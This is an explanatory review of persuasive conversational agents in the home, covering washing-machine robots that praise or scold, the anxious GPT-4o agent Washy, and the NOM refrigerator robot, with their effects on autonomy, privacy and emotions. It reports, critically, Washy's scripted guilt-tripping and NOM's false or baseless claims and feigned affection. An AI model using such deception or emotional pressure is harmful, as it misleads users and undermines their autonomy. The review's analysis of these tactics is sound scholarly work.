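# Persuasive, human-like conversational agents in the home: risks to autonomy, privacy and emotional life

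## What persuasive home agents are, and the three concerns about them

Persuasive home agents are talking devices and programs that companies and researchers build to change what people do at home, such as what they eat, buy or wash. For example, a person opens the refrigerator to look for a snack, and a robot head among the shelves recommends one of the healthier items, as in the prototype that *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes. After the person takes something, the robot comments on whether the choice followed its advice.

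The scene raises three concerns. The recommendation bears on autonomy, a person's ability to choose by their own reasons and goals without being controlled or misled. The comment bears on privacy, because the system has to monitor what is taken from the shelf. The remark about compliance, coming from a machine with a face and a voice, may leave the person pleased, guilty or annoyed in a way that a nutrition label would not. These concerns don't always occur together. For example, a silent sensor can record a whole household without stirring any emotion, and a device can make people feel guilty even if it stores no data.

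### The basic terms

A conversational agent is software that interacts with people in ordinary spoken or written language. It doesn't need a body. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't require one in its definition of agents that run on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. An embodied agent has a physical body, or a face that moves and looks at the user. A voice assistant in a plain loudspeaker is therefore a conversational agent but not an embodied one, while the refrigerator robot is both.

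Anthropomorphic design means giving a machine human features such as a name, a face, a personality or displays of emotion. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish these cues, which designers control, from anthropomorphisation, in which users ascribe beliefs, intentions or feelings to the machine. A cue can be as small as the words "I think". But human-like features sometimes strike people as uncanny or frustrate experienced users.

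Persuasive technology is designed to change what people think or do without forcing them. The Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg brought the subject to the attention of computer scientists in 1997. He coined the word "captology" from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies" in *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), the announcement of a conference meeting, and gave as one example a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more fruit and vegetables. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) made intent part of the definition. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because nobody intended the sales. On this account, computers have no intentions of their own and can only inherit them from people. The intention may come from the maker who designs a game to teach children healthy habits, the mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become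 more orderly, or the person who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. One device can inherit several intentions that conflict. A manufacturer may want a refrigerator robot to sell a particular brand of yoghurt, while one partner wants it to help the other lose weight, even if the other wants a sandwich.

Fogg also described three roles in which computers influence people, using office paper recycling as an example. As a tool, a computer could weigh the paper and calculate how many trees it saved. As a medium, it could show a picture of a tree that grows as the bin fills. As a social actor, it could thank people aloud each time they added a sheet. The spoken thanks are social feedback, meaning praise or criticism from an agent rather than facts such as a meter reading.

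### Why thanks from a machine might work

The best-known reason to think that praise from a bin might affect anyone comes from *Computers are social actors* by Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), which gave its name to a line of research. Its central claim is that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. This response is supposed to be automatic, so it does not depend on believing that the computer has feelings.

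One early experiment tested this by putting a computer in the place of a teacher. People tend to judge a teacher's lesson more kindly when the teacher asks them than when a third person does. According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, thirty Stanford students who used computers daily read twenty facts about American culture on a screen and took a twelve-question test. The computer then marked their answers and praised its own teaching. It had no face or name and referred to itself only as "this computer". The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", ten of them on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

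Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered in the other room. Their ratings also varied less, which Nass and colleagues had predicted on the theory that people telling white lies give more uniform answers. But ten students per group is weak evidence for a claim about people in general, and nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost thirty years. When Heyselaar did, with 132 participants in the Netherlands and without the paper condition, both groups gave an average of 5.7. She concluded that the effect may hold only while a technology is new. She also suggested that people may now assume all computers share data through the internet, and so were polite to both. Both her groups scored about as high as the more polite group in 1994, which is consistent with this second explanation but does not establish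 it.

Neither experiment shows how people treat a machine that speaks or has a face. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects social responses to persist with chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. *One size fits all*, however, adapted a test of considerate behaviour between humans to robots and found that people did not show robots the same consideration. A 2025 meta-analysis of text-based agents, which Ferrario and colleagues summarise, found that human-like cues strengthen people's social responses slightly on average, and that the effect varies with the kind of cue and the task. It seems reasonable to expect some social influence from a talking appliance, but finding out how much requires testing the particular device.

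### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that writers use the word "persuasion" in wider and narrower senses. The term "persuasive technology" uses the wide sense, which can include manipulation. In the narrow sense, persuasion means offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the narrow sense when it distinguishes persuasion from two other kinds of influence.

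A kitchen assistant that truthfully tells a resident the fish in the refrigerator will spoil by tomorrow is using persuasion, because the resident can check the date and still order a pizza. Coercion removes the alternatives. A refrigerator that stayed locked until its owner had walked five thousand steps would coerce the owner, who would know it was happening. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how the other person decides. In their household example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house lies that the partner's mother is coming to visit. An assistant could also manipulate a resident without lying, by learning at what hour the resident feels low and suggesting a purchase then.

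It is harder to tell whether an arrangement is manipulative when nobody conceals it but few people notice it. Susser and colleagues consider nutrition labels harmless because they help people reflect, but think that placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias people are unaware of. By that standard, a robot that openly recommends carrots is more respectful than a relative who quietly rearranges the refrigerator shelves, provided the reasons the robot gives are the real ones.

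Philosophers also disagree about whether open emotional pressure, such as an obvious guilt trip, counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues say it is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, because a person who recognises the pressure can take it into account. Other theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, and an obvious guilt trip can count under either definition. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), take the middle position that manipulation is often secret but doesn't have to be. They add that people can be partly aware of an influence, knowing that it is there but not how it works.

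The dispute matters for any appliance that scolds, because it does so openly. The word "manipulation" is clearest when kept for influence that works by deceiving people, or by exploiting their weaknesses in ways they do not notice. Open scolding then falls under emotional impact, and it may still be objectionable.

### The three concerns, stated precisely

The concern about autonomy covers both whose goal the agent serves and how it pursues that goal. The goal can be hard to see from outside. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for the user's health but also optimises for the time the user spends with it. How the agent influences the user matters even when the goal is the user's own. Susser and colleagues argue that someone who is subtly induced to eat better is healthier but has still been harmed, because he no longer understands why he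 acts as he does. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, but expect such cases to be few.

An agent can also support autonomy. In *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) interviewed fifteen people in Britain about smart devices in the home. One disliked the thought of a device restricting what he had for dinner, while another thought automation could be useful for people who have lost their sense of time. Seymour and colleagues trace the difference to two ideas of liberty, freedom from interference and the ability to take charge of one's life. A reminder to take medicine can reduce the first while increasing the second. Clumsy persuasion may fail for a related reason, psychological reactance, which is the irritation and resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under pressure.

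Surveillance concerns depend on what the device senses, who receives the data, and who else lives within its range. Small technical differences changed what the interviewees would accept. One was comfortable with a camera detecting that somebody was present, but found it "a bit freaky" that it might identify the person. Another said, "I wouldn't want my fridge to judge what I was eating". Some of the unease had little to do with where data went. One participant compared a voice assistant to an "invisible person" in the room. Switching off the internet connection would stop the flow of data but might not remove that feeling.

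Surveillance also adds to the concern about autonomy. Susser and colleagues point out that detailed records of behaviour reveal when and how a person is easiest to influence. But useful advice draws on much the same records. For example, a refrigerator cannot suggest a suitable snack to someone with diabetes unless it has information about the diabetes.

Emotional impact covers guilt, attachment and dependence. El-Sayed and colleagues list guilt-tripping, flattery and the exploitation of fears among the pressures that people put on one another and that AI assistants could adopt. They expect intimacy to widen the scope for unwarranted influence. Attachment is an emotional bond with an agent whose absence or loss distresses the user. Dependence is reliance on an agent that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces people, skills or choices the user values. A person can have either without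 the other. A child may love a talking toy and still play happily with friends, while an adult may be unable to plan a meal without an assistant they feel nothing for. A separate worry is emotional deception, which means using displays of emotion to lead a user to believe that a machine has feelings or cares for them.

The arguments about these emotional effects are better developed than the measurements of them. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like agents and found that most focus on risks, while some authors defend such agents as a support for well-being and inclusion. Few of the studies linked observed effects on users to concrete design advice.

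### What is particular to the home

Most of these worries apply equally to a website or a phone, but the home adds repeated contact. People open a refrigerator several times a day for years, so even a weak influence on a habit has many chances to work. It is uncertain whether that influence lasts. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot "friend" over three weeks, and their ratings of its likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. Results from a single session may therefore overstate what a device does in its third month. But Susser and colleagues observe that people stop noticing the technologies they are used to, which makes their influence easier to miss. A talking robot is hard to overlook, but its owner may well stop asking why it recommends what it does.

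Behaviour at home is also private. Seymour and colleagues note that for many people, the home is the one place where they do not expect anyone to watch them. It is where they snack at midnight, quarrel and fall ill.

Finally, the person who buys a device is seldom the only one who lives with it. Partners, children, lodgers, carers and guests come within range of its sensors, often without being asked. In 1998 Fogg described a similar imbalance in restaurants, where a system that monitors whether employees wash their hands benefits customers but reduces employees' privacy and trust. Within a household, the effect depends heavily on who controls the device. One woman interviewed by Seymour and colleagues liked to startle her boyfriend by speaking to him through the home camera while she was away. She thought this was acceptable between the two of them, but agreed that it would be a violation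 if a landlord did the same to a tenant. The interviewees were also more willing to accept monitoring of elderly relatives than of teenagers. All of them were independent adults, and Seymour and colleagues warn that such a sample leaves out the views of the older people concerned.

The cases begin with appliances that have one narrow task, first washing machines that praise or criticise their users and then the refrigerator robot. The robot was tested in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe acts by itself. Amazon's Alexa comes next, as a commercial product with a much wider range of uses. Companion robots for older people and chat toys for children follow, where attachment and dependence matter most. Laws on human-like AI and proposals for safer design come after the cases.

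## Washing machines that praise, scold and worry

Laundry suits experiments on persuasion because the user makes only a few choices, such as water temperature and spin speed, and each uses a known amount of electricity. A group at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands tested whether people save more energy when a robot praises their settings or when it criticises them. Years later, a team in Milan wrote an anxious personality for a washing machine, which expressed distress when people ignored its advice.

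The Eindhoven researchers first added an energy display to a washing machine's control panel, so that people could see how many kilowatt-hours a programme would use while they were choosing it. Midden and Ham (2014), in *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent*, report that the display cut energy use by 18% in both laboratory and field studies. Older schemes sent households their total consumption every week or month, which left people to guess which of their actions mattered. Midden, in *Using Persuasive Technology to promote sustainable behavior*, a slide presentation, puts the effect of such messages at 3 to 10%. The group then asked whether feedback from a social source would work better than the display.

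### Verdicts from a robot cat

Participants programmed a simulated washing machine with a control panel copied from a model then on sale. They chose the settings for a series of tasks, such as washing four pairs of very dirty jeans. The social feedback came from an iCat, a Philips robot shaped like a stylised cat's head that could move its lips, eyes and eyebrows and play recorded speech. It had six favourable verdicts, including "fantastic" and "good", and six unfavourable ones, including "bad" and "awful".

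In the first experiment, 33 people completed ten washing tasks each. Some saw their consumption in kilowatt-hours on a small indicator, while others heard praise or criticism from the robot. Those with the robot used less energy, and the largest reductions followed criticism. Midden's slides give a 47% difference between social and factual feedback, which appears to come from this experiment. That is a large effect from a small sample, with about eleven people in each of three conditions. The laundry was also imaginary, so participants did not have to wear clothes that a cool wash had failed to clean.

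Besides having a face and voice, the robot judged people's energy use. With the indicator, users saw only a number and had to work out for themselves whether 0.8 kilowatt-hours was a lot. Midden and Ham therefore ran a second experiment that included judgement without social features. The screen turned red and a buzzer sounded when a setting used a lot of energy, or it turned green with a pleasant ring when the setting used little. The colours had six levels of intensity, to match the detail of the robot's feedback. Each participant received only praise or only criticism, because people in the first experiment had heard both.

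People again saved the most energy when the robot judged them, and savings did not differ significantly between the numbers and the coloured screen. Criticism also worked better than praise when the people criticised never heard any praise, so its advantage did not depend on the contrast between the two. That advantage was largest when the verdicts came from the robot and was not significant with factual feedback alone.

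*Social influence of a persuasive agent* (2009) complicates the idea that the robot made the difference. In its experiment, 76 people used a virtual washing machine and received feedback from either an embodied agent or a computer. Judgements, especially negative ones, saved more energy than facts, whichever source delivered them. Women used less energy with the embodied agent than with the computer, but the source made no difference for men. The subgroups were small, so this difference between men and women needs to be replicated before anyone designs an appliance around it.

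Midden also describes a test that separated the robot's body from its speech. People received verdicts from either the iCat or a computer, as either spoken words or coloured light. The robot body and the speech each reduced energy use, but combining them reduced it no further. He infers that a single cue is enough to set off an automatic social response, which is close to what Nass and colleagues argued about students who were polite to their computers. If he is right, an ordinary loudspeaker that calls a hot wash "very bad" may influence people about as much as a robot with moving eyebrows.

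### Why criticism worked better than praise

Part of Midden and Ham's explanation is that people generally give bad news more weight than good news, perhaps because overlooking a danger has usually done more harm than missing an opportunity. A system may have to run faultlessly for a long time before it seems safe, and one accident can then make it seem unsafe. Unlike praise, criticism also signals that something needs to change.

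But criticism alone does not show people what to change. Someone who hears "awful" after choosing a very hot wash for cotton shirts can try a lower temperature with the next load of cotton, but the verdict is less useful if the next load is wool. Midden and Ham tested this with 120 people, who received either praise or criticism from the robot. They first had 27 other people sort 16 washing tasks by similarity, then arranged the tasks in two orders, one with similar loads together and one with each load different from the last. Criticism changed behaviour more than praise overall, and its advantage was greater when similar loads were together. Since the tasks were the same in both orders, this supports the idea that people were learning from the criticism. Household laundry is repetitive, so it should offer the same chance to learn.

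The last experiment in the review concerned competing goals. People use a washing machine to get clean clothes, and rarely to save energy. Midden and Ham asked 73 students either to save energy or to save energy and get the clothes clean, and gave each student only praise or only criticism. They scored every change of settings, including those before the final choice, by comparing energy use before and after the change. A negative score meant that the new setting used less energy. The mean score was -.16 after criticism and -.05 after praise.

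Praise also became less effective when students had two goals, but criticism did not. Midden and Ham suggest that a student who hears "fantastic" may conclude that they are saving enough energy and turn to getting the jeans clean, whereas a student who hears "bad" has no reason to switch. This can't be the whole explanation, because criticism outperformed praise even when saving energy was the only goal. Midden and Ham had also expected students with two goals to save less energy overall, but the difference was not significant.

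The scoring method may explain some of the gap between -.16 and -.05. In the experiment with the coloured screen, the red light appeared only when a setting used more energy than the middle of the scale. If the robot likewise criticised wasteful settings and praised frugal ones, energy use had plenty of room to fall after criticism but little after praise. Even if a person ignored the robot and chose settings at random, energy use would then tend to fall after criticism and rise after praise. The same would be true of the red and green lights, but the gap there was smaller, so the scoring is unlikely to account for the robot's whole effect. Comparing the energy used in finished washes by people who heard only praise and people who heard only criticism would avoid the problem.

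The four experiments are also not fully independent. *A persuasive robotic agent to save energy* (2010) had already reported the first three, and all four used the same simulated machine and the same robot. Midden and Ham add that comparing praise with criticism was not the main purpose of most of the studies, and that they reanalysed them to make this comparison after noticing the pattern. The pattern then appeared in new data from 73 students, which counts in its favour. The scores are not in percentages or kilowatt-hours, though, so we can't tell from them how much energy a household would save.

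### When advice provokes resistance

The success of criticism is surprising because the same Eindhoven group had shown that people can resent advice from machines. In an online experiment, the group gave people advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone or with a still picture or short film of a robot. People felt more psychological reactance when the robot appeared, and also when the language was controlling. *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) found that threatening robots provoke reactance especially when their goals conflict with the user's.

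Later experiments with a different robot also suggest that lifelike features can backfire. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots* (2018) tested a robot that had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. Adding head movements, facial expressions and emotional intonation provoked more reactance, particularly among people who felt involved in the task. In *Poker Face Influence* (2018), people played a decision-making game while getting advice through text, from a robot with few social cues, or from the same robot with more cues. The robot with few cues provoked the least reactance.

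Facial expression matters too. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* compared a robot whose eyebrows and lips turned upwards with one whose features turned down. The friendlier face persuaded people more and provoked less reactance. An appliance designed to criticise people would therefore work better without a scowl.

A robot provoked more reactance than text in the Eindhoven experiment, but text provoked more than the plainer robot in *Poker Face Influence*. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) note a similar conflict between the Eindhoven results and a study of dietary advice, in which commands annoyed people more as text than from a robot. They suggest the effect may depend on the subject of the advice.

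Criticism is also different from a command. A robot that calls a setting "bad" leaves the user free to keep it, while one that says "You should wash at thirty degrees" is telling the user what to do. The people in the iCat experiments had agreed to try to save energy, so the robot was commenting on a goal they had accepted, at least for an hour. The experiments also recorded what people did next, while the reactance studies mostly recorded how they felt. Someone who is irritated by a robot can still turn the temperature down while a researcher is waiting for the result, but at home they could switch the robot off.

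Midden and Ham acknowledge that feedback can provoke reactance when it constrains people's choices. They speculate that people may accept criticism more easily from a machine than from another person, because they feel less need to defend themselves. Their experiments did not compare the robot with a human critic, so they did not test this idea.

Cox and colleagues tested styles of correction more directly, though only with hypothetical choices. They asked 158 people to imagine everyday situations, such as wanting a burger and fries or watering the garden with a hose, and to tell a chatbot what they intended to do. One version of the chatbot told them not to do it and to do something else instead. A polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. A third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

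The direct chatbot provoked more reactance and left people less willing to follow its advice. Politeness had the opposite effect, but people found it dull. The pretended slips fell between the two in persuasiveness, and people found them funny and surprising as well as irritating. Boredom may matter more in a kitchen or laundry room than in a single online session, because people at home could hear the same polite suggestion two hundred times a year. Rudeness is sometimes effective, though. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which an impolite robot made people feel more competitive and exercise harder, while some found the polite version insincere.

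### Washy, the anxious washing machine

Current language models can produce far more elaborate emotional reactions than a robot with twelve recorded verdicts. In *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability*, Giudici, Scherini and colleagues (2025) describe Washy, a laundry-scheduling system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They built it at the Politecnico di Milano with colleagues from the energy companies EDF and Edison. It is meant to shift washing to the hours when a home's solar panels produce the most electricity. A user asks when to run a one-hour wash, the software checks a solar forecast and ranks the possible times, and the model presents the best one in ordinary language. A smart plug can then start the machine.

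Giudici and colleagues wrote two versions of the agent. The neutral version is a friendly assistant with no particular character. The personified version speaks in the first person as the washing machine itself. Its prompt, the model's standing instructions, describes it as caring but "slightly anxious", and as "neurotic" when users waste energy. It is supposed to show stress and frustration when people overlook its recommendations, show relief and joy when they follow them, and act tired and irritable outside its regular working hours. The team revised the prompt several times so that the anxiety would not frighten or annoy people.

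Both versions share further instructions for badly timed washes. A period counts as bad if its solar production is below 70% of the best available period's, and as average if it is between 70% and 85%. If a user picks either kind, the agent must suggest a better time before accepting. If the user insists, it must set the reminder "but be sad". Giudici and colleagues note that users may have to insist more than once, because the model sometimes pushes back more than the plan requires. This adds friction without coercing the user, who can still have the 10 p.m. wash after insisting on it and confirming it when the time comes.

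The instruction to be sad also weakens the comparison, because the supposedly neutral assistant received it too. The two agents still differed in name, voice and temperament, but the shared instruction would make any effect of the personality harder to detect.

Giudici and colleagues ran the experiment in a laboratory fitted out as a smart home. They recruited 26 people, mostly in their twenties, from among students, colleagues and personal contacts, and randomly assigned 14 to the personified agent and 12 to the neutral one. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about energy and the environment at least three days before a single session and again at the end of it. During the session, they scheduled washes, including one at the recommended time and one at a bad time such as 10 p.m., started the machine, and tried a few voice commands through Amazon's Alexa.

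The table gives the average answers on seven-point scales, before and after the session.

| What the questions measured | Personified agent | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's ability to save energy | 4.21 to 4.86 | 4.19 to 5.08 |
| Belief that one's own actions help | 5.67 to 6.07 | 5.83 to 5.86 |
| Intention to act sustainably | 4.77 to 5.04 | 5.25 to 5.48 |
| General environmental values | 5.37 to 5.43 | 5.27 to 5.23 |

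Across the combined groups, Giudici and colleagues found that confidence, or self-efficacy, rose from 4.21 to 4.96 (p = .005). The increase did not differ detectably between the two agents (p = .625, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large). The researchers count no other change as significant, although the rise in intentions came fairly close at p = .017. A common correction for testing four measures at once requires p to be below .0125.

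The personality did seem to affect how people felt about the agent. On questions about warmth, closeness and connection, the personified agent scored 5.44 and the neutral one 4.65 (p = .040), a difference Giudici and colleagues describe as only mildly significant. People rated the two as about equally easy to use.

People who used the anxious machine often called it "fun" or "cute". Some found its reactions "dramatic" or "weird", especially when they tried to schedule a wash at a bad time. Giudici and colleagues describe these reactions as a kind of social pressure that could amount to "guilt-tripping" the user. The pressure amused some participants, while others found the constant talk of anxiety and stress overwhelming. One participant looked up the scheduled washes on the web page instead of asking the agent, because it already seemed stressed and they did not want to upset it further.

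A few others also used the web page, because it was quicker or, in one case, because of the energy language models consume. One person's consideration for a washing machine shows that a display of distress can drive a user away from the assistant whose advice it is meant to reinforce, though not how common this is. It also suggests that people may act to spare a machine's feelings without believing it has any. According to Giudici and colleagues, people in the personified group still recognised that they were talking to a virtual assistant.

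### What the Washy figures can support

The abstract of the Washy study states that the agents significantly improve "self-reported eco-friendly behaviors", but the measure that rose significantly was people's confidence that they could save energy. Confidence may help people change their habits, but it doesn't show that they have changed them. The experiment could not measure choices, because participants had instructions on when to choose the good time and when to choose the bad one. It also can't show whether guilt makes people give up a late wash, since participants had instructions to go through with it.

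It is also unclear whether the agents caused the rise in confidence. No comparison group used an ordinary timer or just answered the questionnaire twice, so Giudici and colleagues could not subtract any change that would have occurred without a conversational agent. Participants heard a researcher explain the system and then spent the session thinking about solar power, which could have raised their confidence. Some may also have given the answers they thought the team wanted, a possibility the team itself raises.

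The experiment found no clear difference between the two agents, but with 26 people it was also too small to rule out an effect of personality. Confidence rose by an average of 0.64 points with the personified agent and 0.89 with the neutral one. Given the standard errors that Giudici and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 points in favour of the neutral agent to about 0.8 in favour of the personified one. A difference at either end of that range would be larger than the average gain that the study found.

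Giudici and colleagues also tested each group separately. The rise was significant with the neutral agent (p = .022) but not with the personified one (p = .069), and they suggest that the neutral agent may therefore have more influence on behaviour. This does not follow, because two similar gains can fall on either side of the conventional .05 threshold if they differ slightly in size or variation. Finding out whether one agent worked better requires comparing the two gains directly, and that comparison gave p = .625.

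They see their result as consistent with an earlier Eindhoven experiment, in which a robot's apparent degree of agency made no difference to people's energy use. The results are only loosely similar, since that experiment measured settings on a simulated machine and theirs measured confidence. Still, both are reason not to assume that a more human-like appliance must be more persuasive.

### Practical advice over five weeks

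Neither the iCat experiments nor the Washy study took place in people's homes. A trial in Beijing came closer, although its chatbot had no emotional personality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, recruited 233 students living in university dormitories. After four weeks of ordinary record-keeping, a chatbot sent each student a weekly message for five weeks, from December 2024 to January 2025.

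All the students received a report on their electricity and hot-water use that compared them with similar participants. One group opened it as text through a link, and another saw it as an image in the chat. The third group received the image along with suggestions written for them by a language model. A message might propose a slightly shorter shower, fit the change into the student's usual routine and estimate the monthly saving in familiar terms. The model drew on each student's profile, recent consumption and earlier conversations, and on a library of published advice.

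Rooms in the group with personal suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity a day than rooms in the text group (p = .014), equivalent to a saving rate 18.3 percentage points higher. The image alone brought no clear improvement, so the suggestions probably account for most of the difference. The hot water saving was smaller and less certain, at 9.8 percentage points (p = .087).

This trial gives stronger evidence about behaviour than either washing-machine project because it uses several weeks of meter readings and bills. But students copied the readings into the chat themselves (checks found few inconsistencies), and the electricity meter covered a whole room, including any roommates who had not joined the trial. Li and colleagues excluded people with too many missing or invalid entries, which left 169 students in the electricity analysis. Dormitory residents also have fewer appliances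 and simpler routines than most families.

Five weeks is not long enough to establish a habit either. Li and colleagues cite another study in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions, but the gain had disappeared 45 days later. Giudici and colleagues leave longer trials of their own agents to future work, as does *Relational Appliances*.

The Beijing trial did not compare practical advice with praise, scolding or guilt, so it can't show which works best. It does show that a conversational agent can reduce energy use without displaying distress or putting emotional pressure on users. But the system intruded more on privacy than the iCat, which needed only the machine's current settings. To personalise its advice, it collected daily readings, psychological questionnaires and a growing record of conversations.

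### Emotional pressure as a tool

The case for emotional pressure rests mainly on the iCat, where the effective feedback was brief criticism of something the user could change at once. The experiment with similar loads suggests that being able to act on the criticism immediately matters. A nurse who comes home from a late shift and needs a clean uniform by morning can't wait for sunshine to run the machine. She can't learn anything from criticism then, but it may still make her feel bad. Washy's prompt called for sadness whenever a user insisted on a poor time, with no exception for people with good reasons.

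Washy's distress also gives the user less information than the robot's verdicts do. "Bad" means, roughly, that a setting uses a lot of energy. Washy's sadness adds no information about energy, because Washy already labels a time as good, average or bad based on the solar forecast. If the sadness changes anyone's mind, it does so by making the user feel responsible for the machine's mood. This happens openly, so Susser and colleagues would usually call it a failed attempt at manipulation. The participant who avoided the agent suggests that people can recognise that an emotional display is meant to influence them and still adjust their behaviour to it.

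There is no evidence yet that this kind of pressure saves energy, and there are already signs of its drawbacks. People felt closer to the anxious machine, but the experiment detected no additional gain in confidence and did not measure energy use. Some participants felt overwhelmed within a single session. A household that runs four washes a week would use the same agent about two hundred times a year, and the amusement that softened the guilt in Milan might not last that long. A useful trial would give some households criticism of their settings, others an agent that becomes upset, and others only practical advice, then record their meter readings and how many of them switched the agent off.

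## A robot head in the refrigerator that recommends snacks

Timothy Bickmore, Mehdi Arjmand and Yunus Terzioglu of Northeastern University in Boston built a robot called NOM, short for Nutrition Optimization Module, and put it inside a refrigerator. NOM speaks while a person is still deciding what to eat, whereas the robot cat in Eindhoven commented on washing-machine settings after people had chosen them. *Relational Appliances* describes how 21 people interacted with NOM in a laboratory furnished as an apartment.

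NOM is a human-sized head with an animated face projected from behind. It stood at eye level in the middle of a full-sized LG refrigerator, where it could turn towards a particular food, nod and change its expression. To find a face and voice that people would accept, the researchers asked 136 people online to rate 26 combinations. They also had to put the refrigerator in "Sabbath" mode, which switches off the interior light, so that the projected face would be visible.

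### A few seconds at the open door

*Relational Appliances* cites an average of about seven seconds for how long people keep a refrigerator open, and in early trials users often shut the door before NOM had finished one long sentence. The researchers therefore cut explanations and most of the politeness from the script. On each visit, NOM gives a short greeting and immediately recommends an item. After the person takes something, NOM remarks in a neutral tone on whether they followed its advice, then invites them to chat and ends with a brief farewell.

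With this order, people can easily skip the chat but not the recommendation. It also leaves no point at which the robot could give reasons. The researchers wanted a confident recommendation that could influence a choice within seconds, rather than an argument or a lesson.

In the experiment, the door stayed open for about 45 seconds, more than six times the usual average. Participants had two minutes to fetch each snack and usually stayed to talk. A parent getting milk for a crying child would give the robot much less time, and the study can't show whether its advice would work then.

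NOM was also less capable than it seemed. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden research assistant watched and listened through three cameras covering the living room and kitchen, and triggered every line the robot spoke. Participants therefore didn't experience the mistakes that speech recognition and computer vision make. A commercial version might sometimes mistake a pudding for an apple and congratulate the person on their choice, and people could lose patience with it.

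*Relational Appliances* describes the refrigerator as a fairly private place to talk because the open door hides the user from others in the room, and participants agreed. The door may give the user some privacy from flatmates, but it gives none from the machine or, in this study, from the research assistant.

### The five appeals, and whether they were true

NOM's recommendations relied on techniques that salespeople have long used. The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted these into seven principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026, *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*). NOM's recommendations used five of them, each for a particular food.

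NOM promoted yoghurt by appealing to scarcity, since people tend to want something more when it is running out. It announced "We're going to run out of yogurt soon!" and urged the person to take one first. The warning was true if only a few were left, and the researchers controlled how many there were. Even a true warning would not be a reason to think yoghurt is healthier than the other snacks.

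NOM appealed to authority when it recommended the overnight oats. It introduced itself "as your certified nutrition robot" and added that the oats' protein "fits your needs right now". *Relational Appliances* names no organisation that certified the robot, and the researchers wrote the line in advance, so it could not depend on what a particular person needed. The oats' good nutritional grade was a sound reason to recommend them, but the robot didn't mention the grade.

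People are readier to agree with someone who seems to like them, and NOM's line about fruit began "I love how you take care of yourself". A scripted robot has no such feeling, and on a first visit it could not have seen how the person takes care of themselves. The line is a small emotional deception, although some people may hear it as a pleasantry, like "we value your call" in a telephone queue.

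Reciprocity is the sense of owing something in return for a favour. NOM offered sparkling water with the words "I pre-chilled it just for you". The words "just for you" create the obligation, but they were false, because the refrigerator had chilled the water along with everything else, for anyone who wanted it.

An alternative line about fruit used social proof, people's tendency to do what others do: "The other volunteers I've worked with all chose fruit." This is true only if every earlier volunteer took fruit at least once. That is possible, but participants did not follow NOM's recommendation on nearly half of their trips, and the line was scripted to be the same regardless of what earlier volunteers had chosen.

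At least three of the five lines therefore contained a claim that was false or that the robot had no basis for making, and the other two could be true only by luck or because the researchers had arranged it. Only the line about oats mentioned a nutrient.

Such lines might work anyway, for a reason found in the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion. As Vonschallen and colleagues explain, people weigh a message's arguments when they have the motivation and ability to think about it. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or whether others agree. Few people want to deliberate in front of an open refrigerator, so it is a good place for such cues. But changes of mind based on cues tend to be more temporary, which would be a drawback in a device meant to improve someone's diet.

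NOM could easily have used more honest lines, such as telling people that the oats had a better nutritional grade than the chocolate. But some of the original lines could be true only if the refrigerator collected more data. It would have to count the yoghurt pots to warn truthfully that they were running out. In a household of two, an accurate statement about what everyone else chose would reveal one partner's snacking to the other. No amount of monitoring would make the line about the robot's affection true.

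### What people chose

The researchers randomly assigned 13 people to hear recommendations and 8 to hear only facts and stories about refrigerators. Everyone watched half an hour of comedy clips with five breaks, when the television prompted them to get a snack. They had to take exactly one item each time but didn't have to eat it. Of the fourteen kinds of snack on the shelves, seven had a grade of A or B on Nutri-Score, a nutrition label that runs from A to E, and seven had a D or E. NOM recommended only items from the healthier half.

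To estimate how often people would have taken the recommended items anyway, the researchers used the choices of the group that only chatted. The table also converts the percentages into snacks out of five.

| Measure | With recommendations | Chat only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the item NOM recommended | 54.9% (2.7 of 5) | 21.3% (1.1 of 5) | .005 |
| Took any healthy snack | 73.1% (3.7 of 5) | 56.3% (2.8 of 5) | .117 |
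| Time to choose | 14.3 seconds | 21.4 seconds | < .001 |
| Time with the door open | 43.5 seconds | 46.6 seconds | .31 |

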